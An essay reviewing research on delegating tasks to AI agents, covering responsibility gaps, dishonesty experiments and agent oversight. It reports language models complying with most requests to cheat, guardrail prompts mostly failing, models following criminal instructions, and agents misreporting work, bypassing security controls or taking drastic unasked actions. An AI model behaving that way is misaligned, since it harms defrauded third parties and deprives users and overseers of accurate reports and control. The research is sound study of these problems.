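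Sparrow argued against delegating killing to autonomous weapons on the grounds that war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and that nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Making the weapons more accurate would not weaken either premise. But Porter and Köhler dispute the second premise, that there is a responsibility gap, in different ways.

Another argument against such weapons doesn't depend on the gap. It holds that nobody may deliberately kill a person unless someone has weighed the reasons for and against killing him and could have decided to spare him. A machine doesn't weigh reasons in this sense, so the decision to kill must not be left to it, even if it never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. But an artillery crew may shell a point on a map without ever learning who was there. If it is enough that an officer weighed the attack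 as a whole, then a commander who sends out an autonomous aircraft may have done that too. The argument is more convincing for executions or hunting down a named man, where somebody clearly has to make a decision about him. But if the weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, those who die because commanders refuse to use it have a serious complaint.

A different objection applies to judgements that must rest on reasons someone holds. Suppose a judge sends a woman to prison for four years. The court owes her reasons from someone who holds them and would have to reconsider if she showed that they were bad. If nobody holds the reasons behind a machine's output, a court that simply passes the output on has not given her what it owes her. This objection applies even if the machine chooses the same sentences a wise judge would have chosen.

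Millar and Kerr run into the same difficulty, which they call a paradox. Evidence leads a hospital to delegate to the robot, but when a patient dies and her family sues, the hospital can only cite the robot's record in its defence and cannot explain why she got this treatment. Di Nucci and his co-authors compare two poor answers a doctor might give to a patient's question, "It's my first choice" and "It was Watson's first choice". Neither explains the choice, but only the first gives the patient someone to argue with.

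Part of this objection may seem dated now that language models will explain any decision at length, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and it doesn't commit anyone to anything. A judge could check the reasons and adopt them, but he would then have taken advice and made the decision himself. The objection is also much weaker in an emergency. An unconscious patient would presumably prefer a 90% chance of the right treatment to a 70% chance with an explanation. The patient and the hospital want the same thing, whereas a criminal sentence is partly a judgement on the person who receives it.

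Even a patient who seems to share a system's aim may want something else from treatment. Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. A woman of 85 might care more about spending the summer at home than about living until the following spring. Two machines could both predict perfectly and still rank her treatments in opposite orders if one ranking were based on months of life and the other on months out of hospital. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as success before we can say that a machine has made "no more errors than a person". Di Nucci and his co-authors worry that when a company makes that decision, its choice becomes the default in every hospital that buys the system, partly because survival is easy to measure. This is a reason not to let the company choose the aim, though hospitals could still use the machine's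 predictions.

The last objection concerns care whose value depends on who gives it. When a father reads his daughter a bedtime story, part of the value to her is that he is the one reading. Neither a machine with a better voice nor a professional actor could provide that, so the objection applies to delegating to people as well as to machines. Likewise, if a man has a software agent write and send his apology for missing his sister's wedding, she may reasonably think that he hasn't apologised.

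It is less clear how much of the work in a care home is like this. If a robot lifts residents each morning, one may miss the care worker, who was her only conversation before lunch, while another may be relieved that a stranger no longer has to hold her. Whether something is lost depends largely on what being lifted by a person meant to the resident. Even when something is lost, the robot may be worth using if nobody would come otherwise.

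### Choices that are bad whoever makes them

A doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, one aged eighty and the other fifty. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls such choices tragic because two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. He takes the idea partly from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Someone who learns that his wedding was on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday, but someone who gives up a summer in New York for a beach holiday may go on wishing he had gone to New York. Similarly, the doctor who saves the younger patient has still failed to meet an obligation to the older one.

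People who face a tragic choice may persuade themselves that it wasn't tragic, or they may accept it as theirs and live with the guilt, and often with unfair blame from others. They may also pass the choice to someone else, but then that person suffers instead. Danaher's example is the moderators who look through violent and abusive posts for Facebook so that its users don't have to. Present-day machines feel no distress, as far as anyone can tell, so handing a tragic choice to one could spare a doctor, for example, without burdening anyone else.

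For this to work, people would have to accept a responsibility gap, which means they would stop looking for someone to hold responsible for the outcome. Danaher notes another drawback, that people who always hand over their hardest choices may lose the ability to make them. He limits his argument to genuinely tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the values at stake. His argument requires the machine only to be good enough, whereas Millar and Kerr's requires it to be better than the doctor.

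Tossing a coin would also spare the doctor from choosing, and Danaher accepts that drawing lots is sometimes right. But a government dividing money among hospitals wants a method that weighs the considerations, and somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets. Danaher concedes that writing down these weights can make the tragedy harder to ignore. Researchers found this with the risk scores that some American courts use in bail and parole decisions, because no score can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. Danaher answers that designers might sometimes prefer a system whose weighing nobody can see.

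This is the least attractive part of the proposal. The older patient's family would learn that a machine had weighed his life against another in a way nobody could explain to them. The doctor would feel better only because the family had lost reasons they may well be owed. A hospital committee could provide much of the same relief without a machine by writing a rule in advance for allocating ventilators, so that no doctor has to invent one at the bedside.

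Danaher also has to answer Di Nucci, who holds that hospital managers who leave an allocation to a machine are as responsible for it as if they had made it themselves. He replies with the case of two farmers who take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. They can be right to go to him whatever he decides, because the point of using an arbitrator is to separate their choice from his. This is a good reply about blame, but if Williams is right about what a tragic choice leaves behind, somebody ought to regret that the older man died, and the machine won't. The doctor's distress is bad for her, but it may also be appropriate.

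### What people say they want

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people directly which tasks they would hand over. They collected 100 tasks from research papers, news coverage and everyday life, and recruited 1,000 Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant considered one task, either as something they would do themselves or as something they would ask an expert to do. Those who imagined doing the task themselves rated it on four factors, and those who imagined asking an expert rated it on all of these except motivation:

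- motivation, such as whether they would enjoy the task or find it important;
- difficulty, including how much creativity and social skill it takes;
- risk, including how much harm a failure would do;
- trust, including whether a machine could do it reliably and would protect their interests.

They then chose how much of the task to give to AI, from 1 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). The most common answer was 2, meaning the person leads and the AI helps. None of the 100 tasks had an average answer closer to 4 than to 3. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with the belief that a machine could do the task (0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for an expert's, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skill or creativity. After Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests, neither the measures of risk nor people's need for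 an explanation had a statistically significant relation to the answers.

Participants gave jury service 1.4 and reading bedtime stories to one's child 1.8, so they wanted to keep both. They rated a machine's ability to serve on a jury at only 1.2 out of 5, but its ability to read the stories at 3.2 and their own motivation to read them at 4.8. The reluctance to delegate jury service might therefore fade if people came to think machines were capable of it, while the reluctance to delegate bedtime stories probably wouldn't. This is tentative, since each average rests on about five people. Participants also disagreed a great deal, especially about cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner.

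Lubars and Tan expected such preferences to change, and their results are now mostly of historical interest because few people in 2019 had delegated work to a language model. But one finding has held up in a different setting. In Cantucci, Marini and Falcone's experiment with the tower of coloured pieces, people also delegated more to a robot that had succeeded.

If willingness to delegate mainly follows beliefs about ability, it is a poor guide to whether delegating is permissible. An overworked judge might want to leave sentencing to software, but that doesn't show that he may. A surgeon might want to keep performing an operation she enjoys even though a machine does it more safely, and her patients could fairly object. Surveys also tend to ask the person who would delegate the task, but the consequences may fall on someone else, such as a defendant or a care home resident.

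Preferences settle some cases. If the traveller likes choosing his own trains, he needs no further reason to keep doing it. The preferences of the person being helped also matter when the value of the task depends on what it means to her, as it can with help getting out of bed. Lubars and Tan say they want to inform the development of technology, not dictate it.

### Deciding about a particular task

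Many contested tasks contain smaller ones that need not go to the same delegate. Treating a cancer patient involves finding out what she has, predicting how she would do on each treatment, deciding how much sickness a chance of another year is worth, and talking to her about it. Doctors can check a diagnosis, and over many patients they can check predictions. If a machine has a better record than doctors at either task for similar patients, a hospital would need a strong reason not to use it. How much sickness to accept for a chance of another year is mainly the patient's decision, and her doctor can't delegate it to a machine or a colleague without her agreement.

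The judge's task is harder to divide. Software could find similar cases or check his arithmetic, and perhaps predict whether the defendant will offend again. But he has to justify to the defendant how much that prediction should count, so the reasons for the sentence have to be his own even if software makes the prediction.

The manager needs to know how often the lifting robot injures people as frail as her residents, and how often care workers do. She also needs to ask the residents what they prefer. If the robot is safer but one woman still wants a care worker to help her up, her wish should usually decide the matter, because the risk is mostly hers. The exception is if she is heavy enough to injure the care worker's back.

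## Whether delegating changes how people act and whom they blame

People can delegate a suitable task and still use the delegate to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. A restaurant owner who would never lie to the tax office might tell her accountant to reduce her tax bill and not ask how. If the accountant invents expenses, the owner keeps the money and can tell herself that she asked for nothing wrong. If the tax office finds out, she also has someone to blame. An artificial agent might offer her the same two advantages, and several groups of researchers have tested whether it does.

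### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could cheat through a machine. Most of the main experiments used a standard test of honesty, in which a participant sees ten rolls of a die, reports each one, and earns a cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The stakes were tiny, but other researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and misconduct at school.

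In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of four ways of reporting the rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to delegate to one of three kinds of simple program. In the second experiment, with 801 people, those who had a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. The table gives the approximate share of participants who were completely honest, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For the three kinds of program, the last column covers only the people who chose to delegate.

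| Method | What the participant did | Honest, delegation compulsory | Honest, delegation optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Explicit rules | Told the program what to report for a one, a two and so on | 75% (67–81) | 75% (67–84) |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | 50% (43–60) | 50% (37–58) |
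| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% (8–19) | 15% (10–25) |

When delegation was optional, in the second experiment, about half the participants chose to delegate whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Those who chose to delegate might have been less honest to begin with. That can't explain the almost identical results of the first experiment, in which the researchers chose at random who would delegate.

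The 15% figure may understate how many participants were honest. Those with the dial counted as honest only if they turned it all the way to accuracy, and some who stopped one notch short may have been hedging more than planning to lie. But the result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they compared the reported totals instead of sorting people into categories. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press statement on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with a dial cheated as much as they could.

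### Why vague instructions make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by self-image. Most people want to think of themselves as honest, which discourages them from cheating even when nobody would catch them. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll of one as a six has to spell out the lie. Turning a dial towards profit only expresses a wish, so a person can do it without admitting, even to herself, that the program can raise the total only by misreporting the rolls.

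The traveller who wants a cheap ticket to Leeds could end up in the same position. He would probably hesitate to type "say that I have a senior railcard", since he is forty and that would be fraud, but "find me the lowest fare you can" is an ordinary request. If his ticket agent then claims the railcard discount, he gets the cheap ticket and can say, perhaps sincerely, that he never asked the agent to lie.

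Companies set goals like this too. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program that its seller advertised as a way to take every opportunity to raise prices. The US Justice Department sued the seller, alleging an unlawful pricing scheme. Such cases show that a vague goal can lead to wrongdoing. The experiments add evidence that some people keep the goal vague in order to feel better about the wrongdoing, which the cases don't show.

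A delegator can also cheat without giving any instructions, by choosing a dishonest delegate. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people the past reports of several delegates and let them pick one. People preferred dishonest delegates, both human and machine, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write explicit rules. The drop surprised the researchers. Perhaps people feel less like they are lying when a program reports the false number, even if they wrote the rule. Or perhaps lying once, in advance, is easier than lying repeatedly while looking at the die. The experiments can't show how much of the effect depends on the delegate being a machine, because nobody set a dial for a human delegate.

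### A delegate that seldom refuses

Because people now instruct a lot of software in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues could compare human and machine delegates directly. They asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a person and once for a chatbot. Based on what the writers said they had intended, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below that for the dial, even though ordinary language lets people be vague. The study found no sign that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the person.

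The human and machine delegates, however, behaved very differently. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4. The human delegates could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer had wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. When an instruction asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the human delegates complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for GPT-4 and GPT-4 received those meant for people, so it wasn't caused by how people phrase a request to a machine.

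On these figures, 100 requests for maximum cheating would produce 42 frauds with human delegates and 93 with machines, so cheating would more than double even if the number of requests stayed the same.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. Scientific American quotes one participant's instruction to the AI: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Machines carried out 61% of the instructions to declare nothing, compared with 26% for human delegates. This time people did ask machines to cheat slightly more. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%, a difference that hardly matters for one person but would matter to a tax authority.

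The tax results also show that the human delegates were less honest than the headline figures suggest. When told to declare nothing, people and machines each declared the whole income in 35% of cases, but people declared part of it in 39% of cases and machines in only 4%. Many people apparently compromised between their instructions and their conscience, which reduced the fraud but did not prevent it.

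A person asked to help someone cheat may refuse out of conscience. A chef who won't hire a fifteen-year-old for night shifts protects the restaurant's owner as well as the child. Calderonio would attribute a program's refusal to its programmer. But whoever the refusal is attributed to, a delegator whose program never refuses has lost a safeguard that might have stopped her from cheating.

### Guardrails and newer models

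Köbis and colleagues then gave the requests for maximum cheating to four language models: GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 3.3 from Meta. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79% of the requests, and the other three models each complied with 98%.

The researchers also tried three guardrails, which were messages meant to discourage dishonest behavior by the model. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second described misreporting a die roll as dishonest, and the third prohibited it under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's request.

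The outright ban worked best, but only when it came at the end of the user's request. With each of the other five combinations of message and position, the three newer models still mostly cheated. GPT-4, the oldest, became mostly honest with all six. In the tax task, any of the messages made most models, though not Llama, mostly honest if it came at the end of the user's request.

These results are discouraging, because a user who wants to cheat is very unlikely to add a ban on cheating. The company that runs the agent could add one automatically, but it would have to write a separate ban for each kind of dishonesty.

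All four models are now out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments with newer ones. The closest evidence is *I must delete the evidence* (2026), in which 12 of 16 models that had been told to protect a company's profits followed criminal instructions in at least half of the trials, while four, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, resisted. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that models asked about their own attempts to cheat described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Neither result shows whether a current model would tell a small lie for its user, though the differences among the 16 models suggest that the answer will depend on the model.

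*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will most likely increase as people use more artificial delegates. This seems plausible because delegating becomes cheaper and the delegates rarely object. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The owner can hint to her accountant over lunch, whereas her request to a chatbot is probably stored. In both the die-roll and the tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants also said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. These tasks were short and simple, though, and people may feel differently about a real tax return.

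### When people cooperate more through an agent

Some experiments have found the opposite, that people treat others better when they act through a machine. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied situations on the road in which each driver gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The 1,225 volunteers (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019) programmed self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. De Melo and colleagues think this happened because the immediate selfish gain is less noticeable to someone programming a car than to someone driving one.

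Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game that resembles the problem of paying to prevent climate change. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it all. If every player pays a fair share of 2 units a round, the fund reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20.

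When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose one of five ready-made programs to play for her, 13 of 15 groups did, and when each player set up her own program, 7 of 8 did. These samples are small, and if two more of the groups without programs had succeeded, the success rates would have been nearly equal.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe the program as a commitment device. Someone who plays for herself may start generously and then stop paying because others have stopped, or because she hopes they will make up the difference. A program carries on as its owner decided before the game began. (Most participants still said that they would prefer to play for themselves next time.)

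A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It put 460 people into groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything if they missed it. Players who delegated paid into the fund in more rounds. But with three possible payments to choose from, their groups were no more likely to succeed than groups that didn't delegate. With five possible payments, 91% of the groups that didn't delegate reached the target, and groups that delegated reached it less often.

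The programs did not match their payments closely to the target. With three possible payments to choose from, they put in almost 92 units on average in the first game, when 80 would have been enough. A person who sees that the fund is nearly full can adjust her last payments, but a program can do so only if its owner planned for it. Group members also ended up with more unequal amounts when they delegated. Delegation therefore seems to have made people more willing to contribute without making their groups any better at reaching the target.

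These experiments don't contradict the ones on cheating, because their design would make people behave better. Cheating at dice always pays, whereas in the game with a 90% risk, a group that contributes nothing keeps only 40 × 0.1 = 4 units each on average, compared with 20 each if everyone pays a fair share. Even a selfish player therefore has a reason to want the fund to reach its target. In the follow-up, where the risk was 50%, players would average 20 units either way, so they had less to gain from cooperating.

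The instructions were also explicit. A player who wanted to contribute nothing had to choose a program that contributed nothing. Players could not ask for profit and let the machine decide how to get it, so their choice was more like writing rules for the die task than setting a dial.

Delegating to a machine may make people fairer only because it makes them decide in advance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues discuss another experiment by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a machine, and just as fairly when they wrote down beforehand what they would do in each situation. A care-home manager who decides on a quiet afternoon how long the lifting robot should wait for a slow resident may choose more kindly than she would with six people still waiting. If she only tells the robot to finish the round as fast as possible, she never has to think about the slow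 resident. But deciding in advance doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules for the die task cheated.

### Whether delegators escape blame

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers of its competitor Lufthansa noticed that fares had risen sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) examines whether people in practice blame someone less for a decision left to a machine.

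The researchers brought 149 people into a laboratory at a German university. Each had five minutes to solve ten puzzles, which involved finding the missing pattern in a sequence. One puzzle would then be drawn at random, and if the answer was right, a different participant would receive extra money. Before the draw, each person decided whether her own answers or a delegate's should count. For about half of the participants the delegate was another person in the room, and for the rest it was an algorithm. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people did, and each participant saw a chart of how her kind of delegate had performed.

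The participant whose money was at stake could then raise or lower the other person's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. He chose an amount for each of four cases, before knowing which of them applied. The averages were as follows:

| Case | Delegate was a person | Delegate was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, right | 20.28 | 23.78 |
| Delegate's answer, right | 20.94 | 27.00 |
| Own answer, wrong | 7.29 | 8.53 |
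| Delegate's answer, wrong | 8.26 | 12.96 |

The averages are all rewards, so any "punishment" was mostly a smaller reward. When the answer was wrong, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). People who had delegated to another person received 0.97 units more, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators can shift blame to a machine but not to a person.

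The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. One difference was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't mean the two differ significantly from each other, and Feier and colleagues report no direct test. Calculated from their figures, the gap between the two differences is about 3.5 units with a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Delegating to the algorithm also earned 3.22 units more when the answer was right, although that difference wasn't significant either. Participants may have approved of using the algorithm whatever the result.

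The delegators didn't try to exploit the leniency, if there was any. Of those who could use the algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those who could use a person, but the difference wasn't significant. People were more likely to delegate when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a sensible reason to let someone else's answers count.

A wrong answer to a puzzle is also a very mild failure, and nobody in the experiment had behaved badly. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a much graver case, Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

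In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) studied ethical decisions that people made with a human or AI expert, who either gave advice or made the decision. Participants thought the AI was more capable than the human expert but less morally trustworthy, and they went along with it more often. They also held it less responsible and assigned some of the responsibility to the people who had programmed and sold it, as Fossa would recommend.

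People may also blame machines for things the machines didn't do. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had some groups of three people and three programs play the common-fund game. In the groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people believed the humans had contributed more, when the programs had contributed very slightly more. Care home staff who think this way may blame the lifting robot for a late breakfast that was the kitchen's fault, and the manager might not look for the real cause.

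### What people's reactions can't settle

Philosophers disagree about who ought to answer for what a machine does, and these experiments can't settle the question. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) distinguishes work on how AI should be programmed from work on how it affects people's ethical conduct, and the experiments are of the second kind. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, but that is no evidence that pigs can be guilty of murder. Likewise, the fact that some participants held an autonomous weapon responsible doesn't answer Sparrow's point that punishing it would be senseless. Löhr could give their reactions more weight, because he bases a robot's duties on how people criticise it, but a weapon that can't respond to criticism would fail even his test.

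Lenient reactions don't excuse the delegator either. The algorithm in Feier and colleagues' experiment made as many mistakes as the human delegates, and each delegator had seen the record of the kind of delegate she could choose. Someone who chose the algorithm had therefore been as careful as someone who chose a person. If observers forgave her more readily, the difference seems hard to justify, and Feier and colleagues suspect that people wouldn't endorse it on reflection. Porter's strict standard of blame for ordinary users may be too harsh, but the fact that most people are more forgiving wouldn't prove it.

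The same goes for the participants who cheated. A woman who turned the dial to maximum profit wanted the extra 25 cents, which she could get only through false reports. She may have felt less dishonest than if she had typed ten sixes, but that doesn't make her less responsible for the reports. The case is harder if she didn't realise that the program would have to lie. The traveller might be in that position with his railcard discount, since there are many legitimate ways to find a low fare.

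The findings can still affect who is responsible, because responsibility depends partly on what a person could have known. A company that sold an agent with a profit dial in 2015 might have said that nobody could foresee how people would use it. That would be much harder to say after the die-roll experiments. A manager who knows that software usually follows bad instructions also has a reason to state explicitly what it must not do, whereas she might have relied on a human delegate's scruples.

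### An experiment that would settle more

The die-roll experiments never paired a vague goal with a human delegate, and in the puzzle experiment nobody had done anything wrong. A single experiment could cover both gaps. Each delegator would report die rolls through either a person or a current language model, giving instructions either as explicit rules or by setting a vague goal on a dial. The experimenters would randomly assign both the delegate and the form of instruction. The money for any false points would come out of another participant's pay, so that cheating would harm someone.

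The victims would then decide how much to deduct from the delegator's earnings. Half would know only how much money they had lost, and half would also see the delegator's instruction. If the gap in Feier and colleagues' data is real, the experiment would need about 350 people with each kind of delegate, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly five times as many as Feier and colleagues had, and comparing rules and dials as well would require more.

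If people cheated as much with a dial and a human delegate as they do with a dial and a program, the cause would be the dial's vagueness, and designers could greatly reduce cheating by making users state what they want. If they cheated much less with the human delegate, something about machines in particular would be making people more willing to cheat, and clearer instructions would only partly help. The victims' decisions would matter just as much for policy. If victims forgave the person who delegated to a machine only when they hadn't seen her instruction, it would be worth requiring companies to keep such instructions and show them to anyone who was harmed.

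## Whether the delegator can still supervise

A software delegate seldom refuses a dishonest instruction and also makes honest mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether the delegator is watching. In most accounts of delegation, she is supposed to watch. Falcone and Castelfranchi have her decide who will check the work, Porter expects her to justify what the machine did, and a court may find her negligent if she supervised it badly. It would be unfair to hold people to this duty if they couldn't carry it out. A restaurant owner can ask her chef about a single hire, but an agent may take several hundred steps in an afternoon, and its user may have five agents running.

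### Imperfect delegation

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, begin with an ideal case in which everything the machine does serves the delegator's goal as she intended, and she knows how relying on it affects her own beliefs. In that case, she is fully responsible for the machine's actions as well as her own. They think this rarely happens, and describe three conditions that make delegation imperfect.

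Responsibility for a delegated task can be distributed among several people. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel employee who uses software to rate job applicants. Nobody has taught her which cases the software handles badly, and her managers encourage her to use it for everything and leave her little time to do otherwise. If the software treats an applicant unfairly, she and her managers share the responsibility, but it is hard to say in what proportion.

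Under induced acceptance, a person puts up with a system whose goals differ from her own because she would lose too much by avoiding it. She may use a social network, for example, because all her friends do. Its designers want to keep her looking at the screen, though she would get more out of seeing her friends outdoors. Governments can end up in a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that public bodies often delegate on terms set by outside vendors and standardised tools, which reduces their effective control.

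Acceptance through ignorance is the strangest of the three because it can turn out well. A man with misguided ideas about his ideal partner joins a dating app and agrees to an experiment he doesn't understand. The app gives him the match it rates worst, and for the first time in his life he finds someone suitable. Loi and Spielkamp say he had no meaningful control, since he would have turned her down if he had known how the app chose her.

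The dating example limits Di Nucci's argument about control over results. The man on the app got the result he wanted only because the experimenters put him in a particular group, so a good result is weak evidence that the delegator controlled it.

Imperfect delegation also affects what the delegator can say afterwards. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the personnel employee for her reasons. She can truthfully reply that the rating seemed the fairest method she had time for, but that isn't a satisfactory answer, because she doesn't know that the software is unsuited to this kind of post. The example suggests that the answers Porter wants from delegators may be of little use unless the people who chose and built the software have to answer too.

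The traveller who wants to get to Leeds could face all three conditions at once. One company runs his ticket agent, another trained the language model, and a third may own the fare-finder, so he won't easily find out who caused a wrong booking. If the agent favours a retailer that pays commission, and every rival agent does the same, he has to accept that goal to use an agent at all. He may also not know that the agent never checks the slower, cheaper trains.

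### What a delegator has to keep

In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu (2026) argues that delegation is legitimate only if users can still supervise the work, revise it and exercise their own judgement. Mateescu derives five conditions from this requirement, and the table applies them to the ticket agent.

| Condition | What it requires of the ticket agent | How the agent could fail it |
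|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The traveller chose to let it buy tickets and can withdraw the permission | It had the permission by default, and he never noticed |
| Bounded scope | It buys one ticket to Leeds for less than £90 | It books a hotel as well |
| Intelligible oversight | He can find out what it did and why it chose that train | The only record is a log of 600 clicks |
| Contestability | He can interrupt it, change the booking or refuse it | It has already paid for a non-refundable ticket |
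| Preserved capacities | He could still judge whether the journey makes sense | He no longer has any idea what trains to Leeds cost |

The traveller and the agent's designers can decide in advance what the agent is authorised to do and how much it can spend, but overseeing it and being able to contest its decisions take some of his time on every trip. Mateescu expects him to be able to reconstruct what the language model did, on whose authority and for what purpose, but not to understand how it works.

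Contestability is too strict a requirement if it means that the delegator must be able to reverse everything the agent does. A human assistant who buys a non-refundable ticket can't reverse the purchase either, and we still consider that delegation legitimate. It would be enough for the delegator to have a real chance to object before the agent pays.

Mateescu worries mainly about what he calls background delegation, where an agent keeps working while its user does something else. Users of Calendar.help, an earlier program that arranged meetings by email, could see what it was doing and correct it. Users have fewer chances to step in when agents shop, book and negotiate out of sight. Mateescu's possible remedies include regular reviews and requests for active confirmation, but these would help only if people read what they are confirming.

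### Failures that users don't notice

The Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected show what a supervisor would have to look out for. The complaints described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types and seven groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Group of failures | Share of complaints | What the ticket agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too early | 29.0% | Search the same timetable for three hours |
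| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% | Book the 7.15 after agreeing on the 9.40 |
| Misreporting what it did or found | 17.3% | Report a seat reservation that it never made |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Book a hotel, or ask permission for every click |
| Overconfidence, flattery and the like | 6.8% | Insist that the train is direct without checking |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | Send his home address to a retailer that has no need of it |
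| Meeting a target but missing its point | 1.9% | Stay under £90 by buying a child's ticket |

The traveller could catch several of these by glancing at the ticket, but the ticket doesn't show others, such as the address sent to the retailer.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the types. Between them, they recognised all 23 types from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered or apologised too much had encountered one, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A manager who relies on her memory of an agent's past failures to decide how closely to supervise it will probably remember too few.

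Participants also rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The types rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking drastic actions without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done.

The ratings are opinions, and people may call a failure serious partly because it is hard to notice. People also can't report failures they didn't notice. Only one person in 14 said that an agent had exposed private information, which could mean that such exposure is rare or that its victims seldom find out.

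Supervision also takes time. One Reddit user complained that "babysitting" an agent took several times as long as doing the work himself. Suppose the traveller needs 15 minutes to buy a ticket on his own. Asking the agent takes one minute, checking its choice takes three, and one booking in five is wrong, in which case he has to buy the ticket himself. On average he spends 1 + 3 + 15/5 = 7 minutes and saves eight. If a proper check took 12 minutes, he would spend 16, one more than if he hadn't delegated. A busy person will often be tempted to skip the check and spend only one minute, but he may then discover at the station that his ticket is for the wrong day.

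### When output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

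In the tenth month, output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so other factors at the company may explain some of the rise. The number of proposed changes more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many to review.

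| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
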